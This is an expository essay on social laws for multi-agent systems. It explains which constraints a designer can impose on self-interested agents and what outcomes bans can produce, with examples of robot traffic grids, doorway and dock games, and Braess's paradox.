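# Social laws for self-interested agents: which constraints a designer can impose and what they achieve

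## What is a social law, and what changes when agents pursue their own interests?

A social law is a restriction on what each agent in a multi-agent system may do, fixed before any of them starts to act. The agents can be robots, programs or people, and they act in a shared environment. A familiar example is the rule that drivers keep to the right of the road. Drivers who obey it still choose their own destinations and routes, but they avoid meeting head-on without negotiating at each encounter or taking orders from a controller. The designer, a person or body that is not one of the agents, chooses the law.

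Yoram Moses and Moshe Tennenholtz set out the idea of a social law in a 1990 technical report at the Weizmann Institute. *Artificial Social Systems*, their fuller account, starts from examples such as an automated warehouse where fifty robots serve tens of customers at a time. A central computer could control all fifty, but the communication and processing required grow steeply with the number of robots, and the whole system then depends on that one machine. Alternatively, each robot could do as it likes and resolve conflicts as they come up, which works badly if conflicts are damaging or hard to resolve. A social law is a compromise between central control and leaving each robot free to act.

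Yoav Shoham of Stanford took up the idea with Tennenholtz soon afterwards. They had in mind Stanford's Gofer project, which planned to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, with members of the department each programming their own. *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1992) examined how a computer might derive good laws automatically. Researchers still work on the subject. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025), for instance, looks for the law that prevents bad outcomes with the fewest restrictions.

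### Two traffic laws for robots on a grid

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) gives the clearest demonstration of what a law can do. It places m robots on a grid of n rows and n columns, like the aisles of a warehouse, with m growing no faster than the square root of n. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, except that the first move after a stop takes c units of each, where c is greater than 1. Robots receive target points at random times and try to reach them quickly, using little energy, or both. Two robots collide if they are on the same point at the same time.

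Suppose first that the robots cannot sense each other. Traffic Law 1 then requires every robot to keep moving, left along even rows and right along odd ones, and to change rows at fixed places, so that all of them follow the same circuit through every point of the grid. Robots that start at different points and move around this circuit at the same speed never collide. Each robot also eventually reaches every target, but this can take on the order of n² steps. On a 10 by 10 grid the circuit has 100 points, so a robot whose target is one step behind it must travel 99 steps to get there. The law also leaves the robot's programmer nothing to decide. Such an extreme law, which permits each agent exactly one strategy, is called a convention.

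To do better, Shoham and Tennenholtz had to assume more capable robots, ones that can detect another robot one point away. Such robots could be numbered and move in turn, but the time for each journey would then grow with the number of robots, and some robots might find their way blocked. Traffic Law 2 instead lays a coarse grid over the fine one, with blocks 2m points wide between the coarse lines. The coarse lines are one-way lanes that run right along odd rows, left along even rows, down odd columns and up even columns. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and in a tie the robot travelling on a column has priority. A robot may turn only a small fixed number of times, k, before it leaves the lanes for the block that contains its target.

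The robot enters the block at a fixed point and travels along the lowest internal row until it finds another robot ahead or reaches the end of the row. It stops there and waits for 2n + ckm time units. Once it has reached the end of the row and finished waiting, it must get to a second fixed point in exactly 4m − 2 steps, and it can choose a path that passes through its target. It then follows a prescribed route out of the block. The exact number of steps prevents collisions on the stretch where robots choose their own paths. When two robots are heading for the second fixed point, the one that entered the block earlier is always closer to it, so they can never be in the same place at the same time.

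If a robot alone on the grid could reach a target in t units of time and energy, Traffic Law 2 guarantees it a plan that takes t + 2n + o(n) units of time, where o(n) is a term that becomes negligible beside n as the grid grows. For targets far enough away that m is negligible beside t, the plan uses t + o(t) units of energy, hardly more than the robot would use alone. The law adds more time than energy because a robot can switch itself off while it waits. A journey of n steps therefore takes about 3n units of time. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, that is roughly 3,000 units plus the lower-order term, whereas the snaking circuit could take close to a million.

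Even this law is not the best for every purpose. If restarting adds little overhead (the paper suggests c = 1.5), the designer can drop the waiting rule inside the blocks, and a journey takes only about ct units of time but uses more energy. Shoham and Tennenholtz describe the setting as idealised and offer the results mainly as a demonstration. All the guarantees also depend on every robot obeying the law.

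Forbidding all movement would prevent collisions too, of course. What makes Traffic Law 2 a good law is that it forbids enough to keep the robots out of each other's way and still leaves each of them able to get where it is going, in an order that its programmer chooses. Moses and Tennenholtz call the search for this balance the golden mean problem, and their formal definition shows why the balance is delicate. In each state s, agent i has a set of actions that it is physically able to take, A<sub>i</sub>(s). A social law replaces that set with a subset, A′<sub>i</sub>(s). A plan guarantees a goal if it reaches the goal whatever the other agents do. Shrinking the other agents' sets therefore gives an agent more plans that are certain to work, while shrinking its own set takes plans away. Their example is a road junction: as long as a waiting car may pull out at any moment, no other car has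 a plan that is sure to get it across safely. (Finding the right subsets by computer is hard in general, which is a subject of its own.)

### Payoffs, equilibria and worst cases

The robots' only goal on the grid was to reach their targets, and the law could be judged by whether they did. When agents compare outcomes and choose the one they prefer, describing them requires the terms of game theory. *Multiagent Systems*, by Shoham and Leyton-Brown, is a standard textbook on the subject. A small invented example is enough to introduce these terms.

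Two robots, A and B, belong to different firms and arrive at a narrow doorway together. Each can push on or slow down. If only one pushes on, it gets through at once and the other loses time. If both slow down, both get through with a short delay. If both push on, they crash. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff first and B's second. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that agent.

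| | B pushes on | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **A pushes on** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **A slows down** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is a game in the sense used in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998): a set of agents, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan that specifies what the agent will do in every situation it may face. Here each agent acts once without knowing the other's choice, so a strategy is just one of the two actions.

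A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each agent from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. A pushing on while B slows down is one: A would drop from 3 to 2 by slowing down, and B would drop from 1 to 0 by pushing on. The mirror image, with B pushing on, is another. Both slowing down is not, because either robot could then raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by pushing on. An action of that kind, better for the agent than the one prescribed while the others keep to theirs, is a profitable deviation. (There is also an equilibrium in which each robot chooses by the toss of a coin, and they crash one time in four.)

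Not every agent reasons in this way. A maximin agent picks the strategy whose worst possible outcome is best. A robot that pushes on may get 0, while one that slows down gets at least 1, so a maximin robot slows down. Two such robots get 2 each, although this outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. Tennenholtz concedes that the criterion can look questionable at first, since it ignores how likely the worst case is. He defends it with the example of a contractor whose robot must complete some number of tasks, and whose fee depends on how many it can guarantee to complete in the worst case.

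The doorway game is a general-sum game, meaning that the payoffs may add up to different totals in different cells (0 after a crash, 4 otherwise), so the two robots have some interests in common. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, so no outcome is better for both than another. For example, if a guard watches one of two doors and an intruder tries one, the guard might get 1 and the intruder −1 when they pick the same door, and the reverse when they pick different doors.

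When agents act one after another, a game tree, or extensive form, shows the order of moves, which a table does not. Suppose A reaches the doorway first and B sees what A does. The tree starts with A's choice, each of A's two actions leads to a choice by B, and the four end points carry the payoffs from the table. B does best to slow down if A pushes on, and to push on if A slows down. A can work this out in advance, so it pushes on and gets 3. B's strategy now specifies a response to each of A's two actions, so B has four strategies instead of two.

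Tennenholtz calls a law useful if each agent has at least one permitted strategy that guarantees it the minimum payoff the designer wants for everyone, as long as the others obey. Let the minimum be 2. Without a law, neither robot can guarantee itself more than 1. A law that forbids either robot to push on leaves a restricted game with a single cell, where each gets 2. No law could guarantee 3 to both, since no cell gives 3 to both.

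### Obedience and self-interest

The early work assumed that agents would obey the law. Agents on the grid had their own unrelated goals, which could change from hour to hour, but a good law could make those goals compatible, and Moses and Tennenholtz let the designer rule out as antisocial any goal that did unreasonable damage to others. The law then only had to ensure that every agent had a workable plan. They state that their theory leaves out incentives and that agents conform to every law the designer prescribes, and they list incentives among the most challenging directions for further work. Shoham and Tennenholtz ended their 1995 paper by asking what would happen if some agents did not obey, and their 1997 paper set out to identify the laws and conventions that are rational from an individual's standpoint. Laws that agents may break raise different problems from the one discussed next.

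Economists had long assumed the opposite. In mechanism design, which constructs rules for auctions, votes and markets, agents obey no instruction that goes against their interest, so the designer gets results by arranging incentives. The designer might charge a fee of 2 for pushing on at the doorway. Pushing on would then bring 1 if the other robot slows down and −2 if it pushes on, while slowing down would still bring 2 and 1 in those cases. Each robot therefore slows down whatever it expects the other to do, and each gets 2, as it did under the law. The fee changes what the actions are worth but leaves both available, and it requires somebody able to collect it.

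*On social constraints for rational agents* (Tennenholtz, 1999) assumes that agents obey the law but choose whatever serves them best among the strategies it permits. The designer therefore has to predict which permitted strategies they will choose, as well as check that a good plan exists. Suppose the law forbids only B to push on. Both robots could still legally slow down, which would give each of them 2. But A knows that B must slow down, so it pushes on and gets 3, leaving B with 1. An obedient agent that only wanted to get through the door might have slowed down when asked, but to make a self-interested one slow down, the law must forbid it to push on.

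A designer who can forbid anything can solve this by forbidding B as well as A. In the limit, he can dictate a single strategy to every agent, and then their interests no longer matter. Tennenholtz rules this out with a second assumption, that "not any constraint can serve as part of the social law." A constraint is admissible only if the designer is able and entitled to impose it, and the laws he may choose from form the admissible class. Tennenholtz then asks whether that class contains a law under which rational agents will behave satisfactorily in the game that remains once the forbidden actions are removed. The designer specifies beforehand what counts as satisfactory, such as a minimum payoff for everyone or one particular outcome. Tennenholtz studied this question for zero-sum and general-sum games in extensive form, with complete and incomplete information.

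Whether a social law works depends on which constraints the designer can impose, what counts as satisfactory behaviour, and how the agents choose their actions. Suppose the designer in the doorway example has authority over B's firm but not A's, so he can either forbid B to push on or impose no law. If satisfactory behaviour only requires that the robots do not crash, forbidding B to push on achieves it. If it requires a payoff of at least 2 for each robot, and the robots play a Nash equilibrium, neither option works. If both robots are maximin agents, each gets 2 when there is no law. Forbidding B to push on would spoil that result, because A could then push on without risking a crash.

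## Why can some constraints not serve as laws?

In the last doorway example, the designer got stuck because he had authority over only one of the two firms. If he could forbid any action to any agent, he would have no problem to solve in that game or any other.

Suppose the designer wants each agent i to use a particular strategy, s<sub>i</sub>, and forbids it every other. The restricted game then has only the outcome he wanted. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because no agent has another permitted strategy to switch to. Maximin agents reach it too, so the designer need not know how the agents reason. Oesterle and Sharon (2022) observe in *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games* that this turns a game between many players into an optimisation problem for one. The designer finds the best combination of actions and assigns each player its part. The only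 remaining difficulty is the search, which may take a long time in a large game.

Designing a social law is therefore a problem only if some laws are unavailable, as Tennenholtz assumed. A constraint can be unavailable for several unrelated reasons. The reason matters because some reasons rule out a particular ban whatever else the law contains, while others rule out only certain combinations of bans.

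### Rules that agents cannot follow

Moses and Tennenholtz place three conditions on the actions that a law permits. The agent must be physically able to take them. The agent must also know which actions are permitted, so the law must permit the same actions in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart. Finally, the law must permit at least one action in every situation. Doing nothing counts as an action, and a law may forbid it, so a set of prohibitions can create a duty. For example, when a house is on fire, the only legal action may be to help put it out. A warehouse rule that forbids robots ever to stand still in an aisle fails the third condition, because a robot whose battery runs flat there has no legal action it can take.

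Rules that are harmless separately can also clash. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot in a care home. The patient's family want it to leave the room immediately when they come in, and the physician wants it to hold a device immediately when asked. Suppose the family come in just as the physician asks for help. If the robot shuts down, it complies with its norms in a weak sense, since it has taken no step that breaks one, but it has neither left the room nor held the device. Strong compliance, as the paper defines it, requires every step of the robot's run to satisfy the norms, and shutting down does not meet that requirement.

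No agent can comply strongly with every possible set of norms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that an agent complies strongly exactly when it never reaches a state of conflict, in which it cannot continue without violating at least one of its norms. They trace such conflicts to norms that require an action the agent cannot perform, an action another norm forbids, or two actions at once.

They also identify sets of norms with which every agent can comply strongly. Norms that only forbid actions at the next step qualify, because the model gives every agent a waiting action that no norm can forbid. Norms that require an action qualify if the agent can perform it whenever the duty arises and no two duties ever arise together. Norms about order also qualify, such as one that requires a rescue robot to send a message before it leaves a room, although the robot could comply by never leaving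 the room. A mixture of these kinds may not qualify, because an agent cannot obey both a ban on an action and a duty to perform it. In the care home, the designer could remove the clash by suspending the duty to leave while the physician is asking for help.

A social law consists of bans, so it is safe in this sense as long as agents may always wait. Problems arise when the law also bans waiting, because the bans then become duties. However, the theorem covers less than a designer of social laws needs, because it applies to a single agent that looks only one step ahead. It also leaves out the actions of others, which cause the conflict in the care home. With several agents, the designer has to check every situation they can create for one another.

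Some rules fail because they name an outcome instead of an action. A designer may want cars not to collide, but whether a car collides depends partly on the other cars. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, conclude that a norm has to prohibit something the driver controls, rather than simply prohibit collisions. They propose using records of past behaviour to find what to prohibit. If collisions always happen at very high speeds, for instance, the designer can forbid those speeds.

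### Rules that nobody can check

A university may require lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. A computer can easily check that a message contains a grade and some minimum amount of text, but not that the feedback is good. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) use this example in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* to introduce norms whose violation a monitor cannot reliably detect. They replace such a norm with the closest one that the monitor can check perfectly.

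One example of the method involves a car that passes three positions on a ring road and may not exceed 60 mph between the first and the last. Its speed at the middle position can be 60, 70 or 80 mph. The only available camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it cannot distinguish a lawful car at 60 from an unlawful one at 70. The replacement norm may refer only to differences the camera can detect, so it forbids 80 but allows 70.

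In the model of Alechina and colleagues, a norm has a trigger, a state of affairs that it forbids or requires, and a deadline. To replace a prohibition, they narrow the trigger and the forbidden behaviour to the cases in which the monitor can be certain, and treat the deadline as having passed whenever it might have. For an obligation, they narrow the trigger and the deadline in the same way and accept anything that might count as fulfilment. Every breach of the new norm is then also a breach of the old one, so no agent is penalised undeservedly. Among the norms with this property that the monitor can check, theirs misses the fewest breaches. If the norm instead forbade everything the camera could not certify as lawful, it would forbid 60 too, and no car could pass.

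The replacement may be enforceable but still defeat the purpose of the original. A driver who gains from speed and obeys the law will now drive at 70, which is too fast if the designer needed cars to stay at 60. Different equipment would lead to a different compromise. On a long motorway, a few accurate cameras effectively limit speed only near them, whereas many cheap ones cover more of the road but require the designer to adjust the limit itself.

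Drivers who obeyed unconditionally would keep to 60 without a camera, so whether a constraint can serve as a law when nobody can observe a breach depends on why drivers obey. A designer who writes the cars' software or fits a speed limiter need not watch the road. But if he relies on inspections and penalties, he can count on obedience only to rules whose breach somebody can detect.

A similar difficulty arises when everyone can see the action but only the agent knows whether the rule applied. Suppose the law at the doorway gives priority to the robot with the more urgent delivery, and each firm knows only the urgency of its own. Neither robot can tell whether it may push on, so the law fails the condition that agents must know what it permits. The designer could instead let a robot push on only if its own delivery is urgent. Each robot would then know what it may do, but an onlooker who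 saw one push on could not tell whether it had broken the rule. (Private information complicates the design of laws in other ways too, which need separate treatment.)

### Agents and options that are off limits

A designer may also lack authority over some of the agents. A warehouse operator can program his own robots to stay away from the gate, but he cannot keep the couriers' vans that enter the yard away from it, because they follow their own firms' instructions. Any law he makes has to work whatever the vans do.

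Even a designer with authority over everyone may have to treat everyone alike. Oesterle and Sharon allow only restrictions that are identical for all players, both for fairness and because the designer may be unable to tell the players apart. Their example is a version of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can make every driver's journey worse. Two players each choose a, b or c. Each does best with b whatever the other does, but when both choose it, each gets 1. If the designer forbids b to both, one settles on a and the other on c, and each gets 2.

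Separate restrictions could raise the total to 5, with one player playing b and the other barred from it. The best reply to b is b itself, which yields only 1, so the barred player gets at most 1 and the other gets at least 4. A designer who cares only about the total would want to single out a player in this way, and that player would have good reason to object.

A constraint may also be inadmissible because it removes an option that someone has a right to. Suppose safety regulations entitle every robot's owner to stop it at any time. Traffic Law 1 requires the robots on the grid to keep moving, so it would be inadmissible, even though every robot could follow it and it prevents all collisions.

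A right can protect a goal instead of a particular action. Moses and Tennenholtz let the designer specify a set of socially acceptable goals that every agent must always be able to reach. Their law may stop an agent from eating a whole birthday cake, but an agent that wants a piece must be able to get one. Such a right is harder to express as a list of bans the designer may not impose. For example, if two corridors lead to a robot's charging point, the designer may close either of them to the robot, but not both.

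### Rules that are too complicated

A law could in principle specify what each robot may do in every arrangement of all the robots. Ten numbered robots can stand on different points of a 10 by 10 grid in more than 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> ways, so nobody could write out such a law case by case, and no robot could look up the current arrangement in it. Moses and Tennenholtz suggest building laws from a small number of routines, much as traffic laws focus on junctions, overtaking and a few other situations. A robot that uses only approved routines then does not need to check whether its whole plan is lawful.

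The language for writing laws can also be unable to express the rule the designer wants. Dell'Anna and colleagues use norms with the same three parts as the speeding rule: a trigger, a prohibition or obligation, and a deadline. Suppose a robot may pause in a doorway for one step but not for two. In both cases it goes through the same states in the same order, and a norm of this form cannot specify how long it may stay in one of them, so no such norm can rule out the long pause while allowing the short one. The designer would have to add a clock to the facts that the norm can mention.

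A law that is easy to state may still be a burden if it contains many bans. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) look for useful laws with as few constraints as possible. They argue that an agent with more freedom can adapt to changes in its abilities or goals without getting in the way of others.

### Four shapes of admissible class

These grounds lead to different kinds of admissible classes. A ban is a pair (i, a), which means that agent i may not take action a. A law L is a set of bans, and A′<sub>i</sub> is, as before, the set of actions it leaves to agent i. In every class, a law must leave each agent at least one action.

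| Admissible class | Laws the designer may choose | Grounds that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bannable list | Any L ⊆ B, where B is a fixed list of bans | An agent is out of reach; a right protects an action; nobody can observe an action |
| Common list | Any L for which A′<sub>i</sub> is the same set R for every agent | The law may not single anyone out; the designer cannot tell the agents apart |
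| At most k bans | Any L with \|L\| ≤ k | A longer law would be too complex or too burdensome |
| Public conditions | A permitted set A′<sub>i</sub>(f) for each agent i and each public fact f | Only the agent knows some of the facts; nobody can check them |

The doorway game is small enough to count the laws in each class. A robot can have both actions open to it, only pushing on, or only slowing down, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 laws in all. If the designer can forbid only B to push on, the list B contains a single ban and he has two laws, that ban or nothing. With a common list he has three, because both robots must get the same permitted set. (A common list presupposes that the agents have the same actions to begin with.)

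If the designer may impose at most one ban, he can leave the game alone or forbid any one of the four actions, which makes five laws. If the limit k is 2, all nine laws are available, and he can again dictate the outcome. Dictating an outcome requires banning all but one of each agent's actions. With ten agents and five actions each, that takes 40 bans, so a limit of 40 or more excludes no laws. The number of bans is also a crude measure of complexity, since "keep right" is a short rule that forbids many manoeuvres.

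A law's conditions must be public. The fact f stands for everything about the situation that all the agents and the designer can observe, and if f is the same in two situations, the law must permit the same actions in both. This is stricter than Moses and Tennenholtz's condition, which lets an agent's permitted actions depend on anything that agent knows. A designer with no other restrictions could still dictate one action to each robot for each public fact. He could give priority to the robot coming from the north, for example, but not to the one with the more urgent delivery.

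Clashing rules and protected goals fit none of the four shapes exactly, because they exclude combinations of bans that would be admissible individually. When a designer faces several limits at once, the admissible class contains only the laws that meet all of them. Sometimes a law meets a requirement in form only. For example, a rule that the robot from the south must slow down applies to both robots alike, but if A always comes from the north, the rule restricts only B, without naming it.

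## Which outcomes can a law produce in a one-shot game?

The simplest setting is a one-shot game, in which every agent acts once without seeing what the others do. (Agents that act in turn need a game tree and a separate treatment.) Suppose the agents will play a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, which is the game left after the law's bans. The designer wants a law that makes a particular outcome, the target, an equilibrium of this game.

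### The condition on profitable deviations

A ban removes an action without changing the payoffs of the outcomes that remain possible. *Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) defines this operation as a deletion. For a designer who can ban only the actions on a given list, these unchanged payoffs determine which target outcomes are achievable.

Suppose the designer wants the agents to play s, in which agent i takes the action s<sub>i</sub>. Let (i, a) be the ban that forbids agent i from taking action a, and let D be the set of bans (i, a) for which agent i would gain by switching from s<sub>i</sub> to a while the others keep to s. If the designer may impose any of the bans on a list B, the designer can make s a Nash equilibrium exactly when B contains every ban in D.

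To prove this, suppose first that all of D is on the list, and let the designer ban exactly D. Every agent keeps its target action, because s<sub>i</sub> is not a profitable deviation from itself. None of an agent's remaining actions gives it a higher payoff than s<sub>i</sub>, so no agent gains by switching. (Randomising doesn't help, since the payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from its actions.) Now suppose some profitable deviation is missing from the list. Under any law the designer chooses, one agent still has that action and gains by switching to it, so s is not an equilibrium.

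The proof also shows that D is the smallest law that makes s an equilibrium, since any other such law must contain all of D. A designer who may impose at most k bans can therefore make s an equilibrium exactly when D has at most k members. If the law may depend on public facts, the designer can apply this test separately for each fact.

If both robots would otherwise slow down at the doorway, either one can gain by pushing on instead. The designer with authority over only B's firm could ban B from pushing on but not A, so he could not make slowing down by both robots a stable outcome.

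The number of bans can vary greatly between targets in the same game. Zhang (2024), in *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games*, uses this example, in which each player chooses 0, 1 or 2:

| | Player 2: 0 | Player 2: 1 | Player 2: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: 0** | 100, 100 | 0, 102 | 0, 102 |
| **Player 1: 1** | 102, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: 2** | 102, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

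Without a law, the players can settle on 1 and 1 or on 2 and 2, for a total of 3 or 4. If both played 0 they would get 100 each, but either could then get 102 by playing 1 or 2. A designer who wants this outcome has to ban both of those actions for both players, and those four bans leave only one cell. Suppose he would also accept 0 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, with a total of 102. The only profitable deviation is for player 1 to switch to 1, which would raise its payoff from 0 to 1, so a single ban is enough. (Zhang uses small payments instead of bans to bring about the same two outcomes.)

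Testing one target outcome takes little work. With ten agents and five actions each, the designer compares each agent's target action with its four alternatives, which makes 40 comparisons. If the designer instead wants to find the best achievable outcome, he may have to consider all 9,765,625 possible outcomes.

### One rule for everyone

The condition is stricter when the law must forbid the same actions to every agent. Banning an action to stop one agent from deviating then also bans it for any agent that must play it in the target outcome. The designer can therefore make the target an equilibrium exactly when no agent can profit by deviating to an action that the target requires of another agent.

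The proof is short. If no action has both roles, the designer forbids everyone all the actions that are profitable deviations for anyone. All the agents keep their target actions and lose whatever would have tempted them away. If some action does have both roles, a common law either forbids it, which makes the target impossible, or permits it, in which case the tempted agent takes it. (If the designer may forbid only certain actions, the profitable deviations must be among those too.)

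A target in which all the agents take the same action always passes this test, because a profitable deviation must be a different action from the one the agent is already taking. The requirement to treat everyone alike therefore matters only when the designer wants agents to take different actions.

Another invented game shows a possible drawback of the requirement. Two robots, A and B, want the same loading dock, and each can use it or wait. If both use it, they get in each other's way.

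| | B uses | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **A waits** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |

A robot gets more by using the dock than by waiting, whatever the other robot does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the other uses the dock, and 5 instead of 2 if the other waits. Without a law, both robots use the dock, and their total is 2. If the designer forbids both to use it, each gets 2 and the total is 4. The only other ban that applies to both robots is a ban on waiting, which leaves the total at 2.

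The total payoff is highest, at 5, when only one robot uses the dock. If that robot is A, B can raise its own payoff from 0 to 1 by using the dock too, so the law has to ban B but not A, which a common law cannot do. Banning only B leaves it with 0, less than it had without any law. A designer who wants every robot to get at least 2 should choose the common ban, even though the total is lower.

If the robots meet at the dock every day, a designer who may treat them differently can do better by forbidding B to use the dock on odd dates and A on even dates. Each robot then averages 2.5, assuming they treat each day as a separate game.

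### Steering one agent by restricting another

The designer can sometimes change an agent's behaviour without restricting that agent, unlike in the examples so far. Suppose a supplier's robot can share all of its warehouse map with a customer's robot or withhold part of it. The customer's robot can do nothing or carry out an audit, which lowers its payoff by 1. The numbers are again invented.

| | Customer ignores | Customer audits |
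|---|---|---|
| **Supplier shares** | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Supplier keeps** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ignoring gives the customer a higher payoff whatever the supplier does. The supplier knows this and keeps its data, so the payoffs are 3 and 1. The designer wants the supplier to share its data but cannot ban keeping it, because the supplier has a right to do so. The designer therefore cannot get the supplier to share without an audit, because keeping the data would be a profitable deviation.

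The designer can produce the outcome in which the supplier shares and the customer audits. If the customer audits, the supplier would lose by keeping, since its payoff would drop from 2 to 0. The customer would gain by ignoring, which saves the cost of the audit, but the designer can ban ignoring. The supplier then expects an audit and shares, so its payoff falls from 3 to 2 and the customer's rises from 1 to 3.

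The law restricts only the customer, yet the customer gains and the supplier loses. A promise to audit would not have achieved this, because the supplier would know that the customer would still do better by ignoring. The ban makes the audit certain, but it works only if the supplier knows about it. Otherwise, the supplier would keep its data and both would get 0.

The ban's effect also depends on the agents playing an equilibrium. If both are maximin agents, the supplier shares without any law, because it could get 0 by keeping, and the customer ignores, because it could get 0 by auditing. The supplier then gets 2 and the customer gets 4, and the ban would only lower the customer's payoff by 1.

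Game theorists know this effect from the study of commitment, in which one player, the leader, binds itself to a strategy before the other chooses. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) includes a game where the leader gains by committing to an action that would otherwise be its worse choice, whatever the other player did. In the audit game, the law commits the customer in the same way.

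The customer would do better than under a ban on ignoring if the law instead required it to audit at random on slightly more than one visit in three. Keeping would then bring the supplier slightly less than 2 on average, so it would still share, and the customer would average almost 3.67 instead of 3. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, prove that in two-player games without certain kinds of ties, if a player's best commitment brings it more than any Nash equilibrium would, that commitment is a random mixture of actions. A law that prescribes a mixture goes beyond banning actions, though, and an inspector would have to observe many visits to tell whether the customer was complying.

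Whether a restricted agent gains or loses depends on how the others respond. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, examine a player who can choose from only part of its usual range. In one of their examples, two identical firms decide at the same time how much to produce. In equilibrium, each produces 5/11 and earns about 0.12 by their profit formula. If the first firm must produce at least 1, it produces exactly 1, its rival's best response is to produce nothing, and the first firm earns 0.4. If the first firm may produce at most 1/3, its rival produces more, and the first firm earns only about 0.08.

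A player who can restrict an opponent's actions, but cannot limit the opponent to a single action, sometimes does best by imposing no restriction. Bizzotto and colleagues cite this result from Pei (2016).

### Why this cannot happen in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player never gains by losing options. Each of the player's strategies, including random mixtures, guarantees a minimum average payoff, whatever the opponent does. The highest of these minimums is the game's value to the player, and by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the player gets exactly this value in every Nash equilibrium. Losing options only removes strategies from the comparison, so it cannot raise the value.

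If a law forbids a player some actions, each remaining strategy keeps the same worst case, because the opponent's options and the payoffs have not changed. The player's value is the highest of these worst cases, so removing strategies cannot raise it.

The guard who can watch only one of two doors illustrates the result. If he chooses a door at random, he gets 0 on average. If a law forbids him to watch the second door, the intruder uses it every time, and the guard gets −1. A designer who wants the guard to do better has to restrict the intruder. The result extends to games in which players act in turn. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022) proves that a leader in a zero-sum game gets no more than its maximin value by committing.

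Most of the argument also applies to the audit game. The customer could guarantee itself 1 by ignoring, but after the ban it can guarantee itself only 0, as the proof requires. Its equilibrium payoff nevertheless rises from 1 to 3. The guaranteed and equilibrium payoffs can differ because the supplier is trying to maximize its own payoff, not to minimize the customer's. In a zero-sum game, maximizing its own payoff would also minimize the customer's.

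### A ban on thousands of drivers

Braess's paradox, which Dietrich Braess described in 1968, shows how a ban that applies to everyone can affect a large group of agents. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B always take 45 minutes. In equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

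The city then opens a road from A to B that takes no time. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, less than the 45-minute alternative. Every driver therefore takes both narrow roads and the new link between them, for a journey of 80 minutes. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto show that this is the only equilibrium. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85 minutes.

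Closing the link is a common ban, and it passes the test for such bans. When the drivers divide evenly between the old routes, a single driver could cut the journey from 65 minutes to about 40 by using the link. No other deviation is profitable, and the target doesn't require anyone to use the link. If the city forbids everyone to use it, each of the 4,000 drivers saves 15 minutes.

A city with authority over only some of the drivers cannot restore the 65-minute outcome, but it may still help. If it bars 2,000 of them from the link, they divide evenly between the old routes and take 75 minutes, while the others use the link and take 60. Both times are shorter than the 80 minutes everyone takes when no one is barred. But if the city bars only 500, those drivers take 82.5 minutes, so they are worse off than with no ban and only the others benefit.

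The city can reduce total travel time slightly more by letting 500 drivers use the link and barring the other 3,500 than by closing it completely. The average journey then takes about 64.7 minutes instead of 65. As at the dock, unequal treatment gives a better total, but the barred drivers are worse off, with journeys of 67.5 minutes. In other networks, closing the new link does minimise the total. Nagurney gives an example in which a new link raises everyone's travel cost from 83 to 92, and a controller who assigned routes to minimise the total would leave the link empty.

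The effect also occurs in real road networks. *Cities at Play* (Gairing, Vetta and Zhao, 2026) describes it as common for road closures and similar measures to speed up traffic for everyone. For instance, traffic around Seoul moved faster after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway. But the model keeps the number of drivers fixed, whereas some people respond to a closure by not driving, so such cases are weaker evidence for the effect than they seem.

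### When there is more than one equilibrium

Making the target an equilibrium does not ensure that the agents will play it. In the stag hunt, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* presents it, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. If both go after the stag, they catch it and each gets 2. A hunter who goes after a hare catches it without help and gets 1, but one who goes after the stag alone gets 0.

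Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, so no hunter gains by deviating from it alone, and the least law bans nothing. But hunting hares is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to the stag alone would get 0 instead of 1. The empty law therefore meets the condition, but the hunters may still all hunt hares and get half of what they would get by hunting the stag together.

The designer could simply tell the hunters which equilibrium he prefers. Zhang argues that people who trust an authority will follow its recommendation if they expect others to do so, since following it is then in their own interest. This is plausible when everyone prefers the recommended equilibrium, as in the stag hunt, but less so when the agents already have a habit. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues assume that agents keep playing the equilibrium they have inherited as long as it remains an equilibrium.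 They use this assumption as a simple way to represent habit, sunk costs and similar obstacles, and don't claim that it always holds. If it does, hunters who are used to hunting hares will keep doing so until a law forces them to change.

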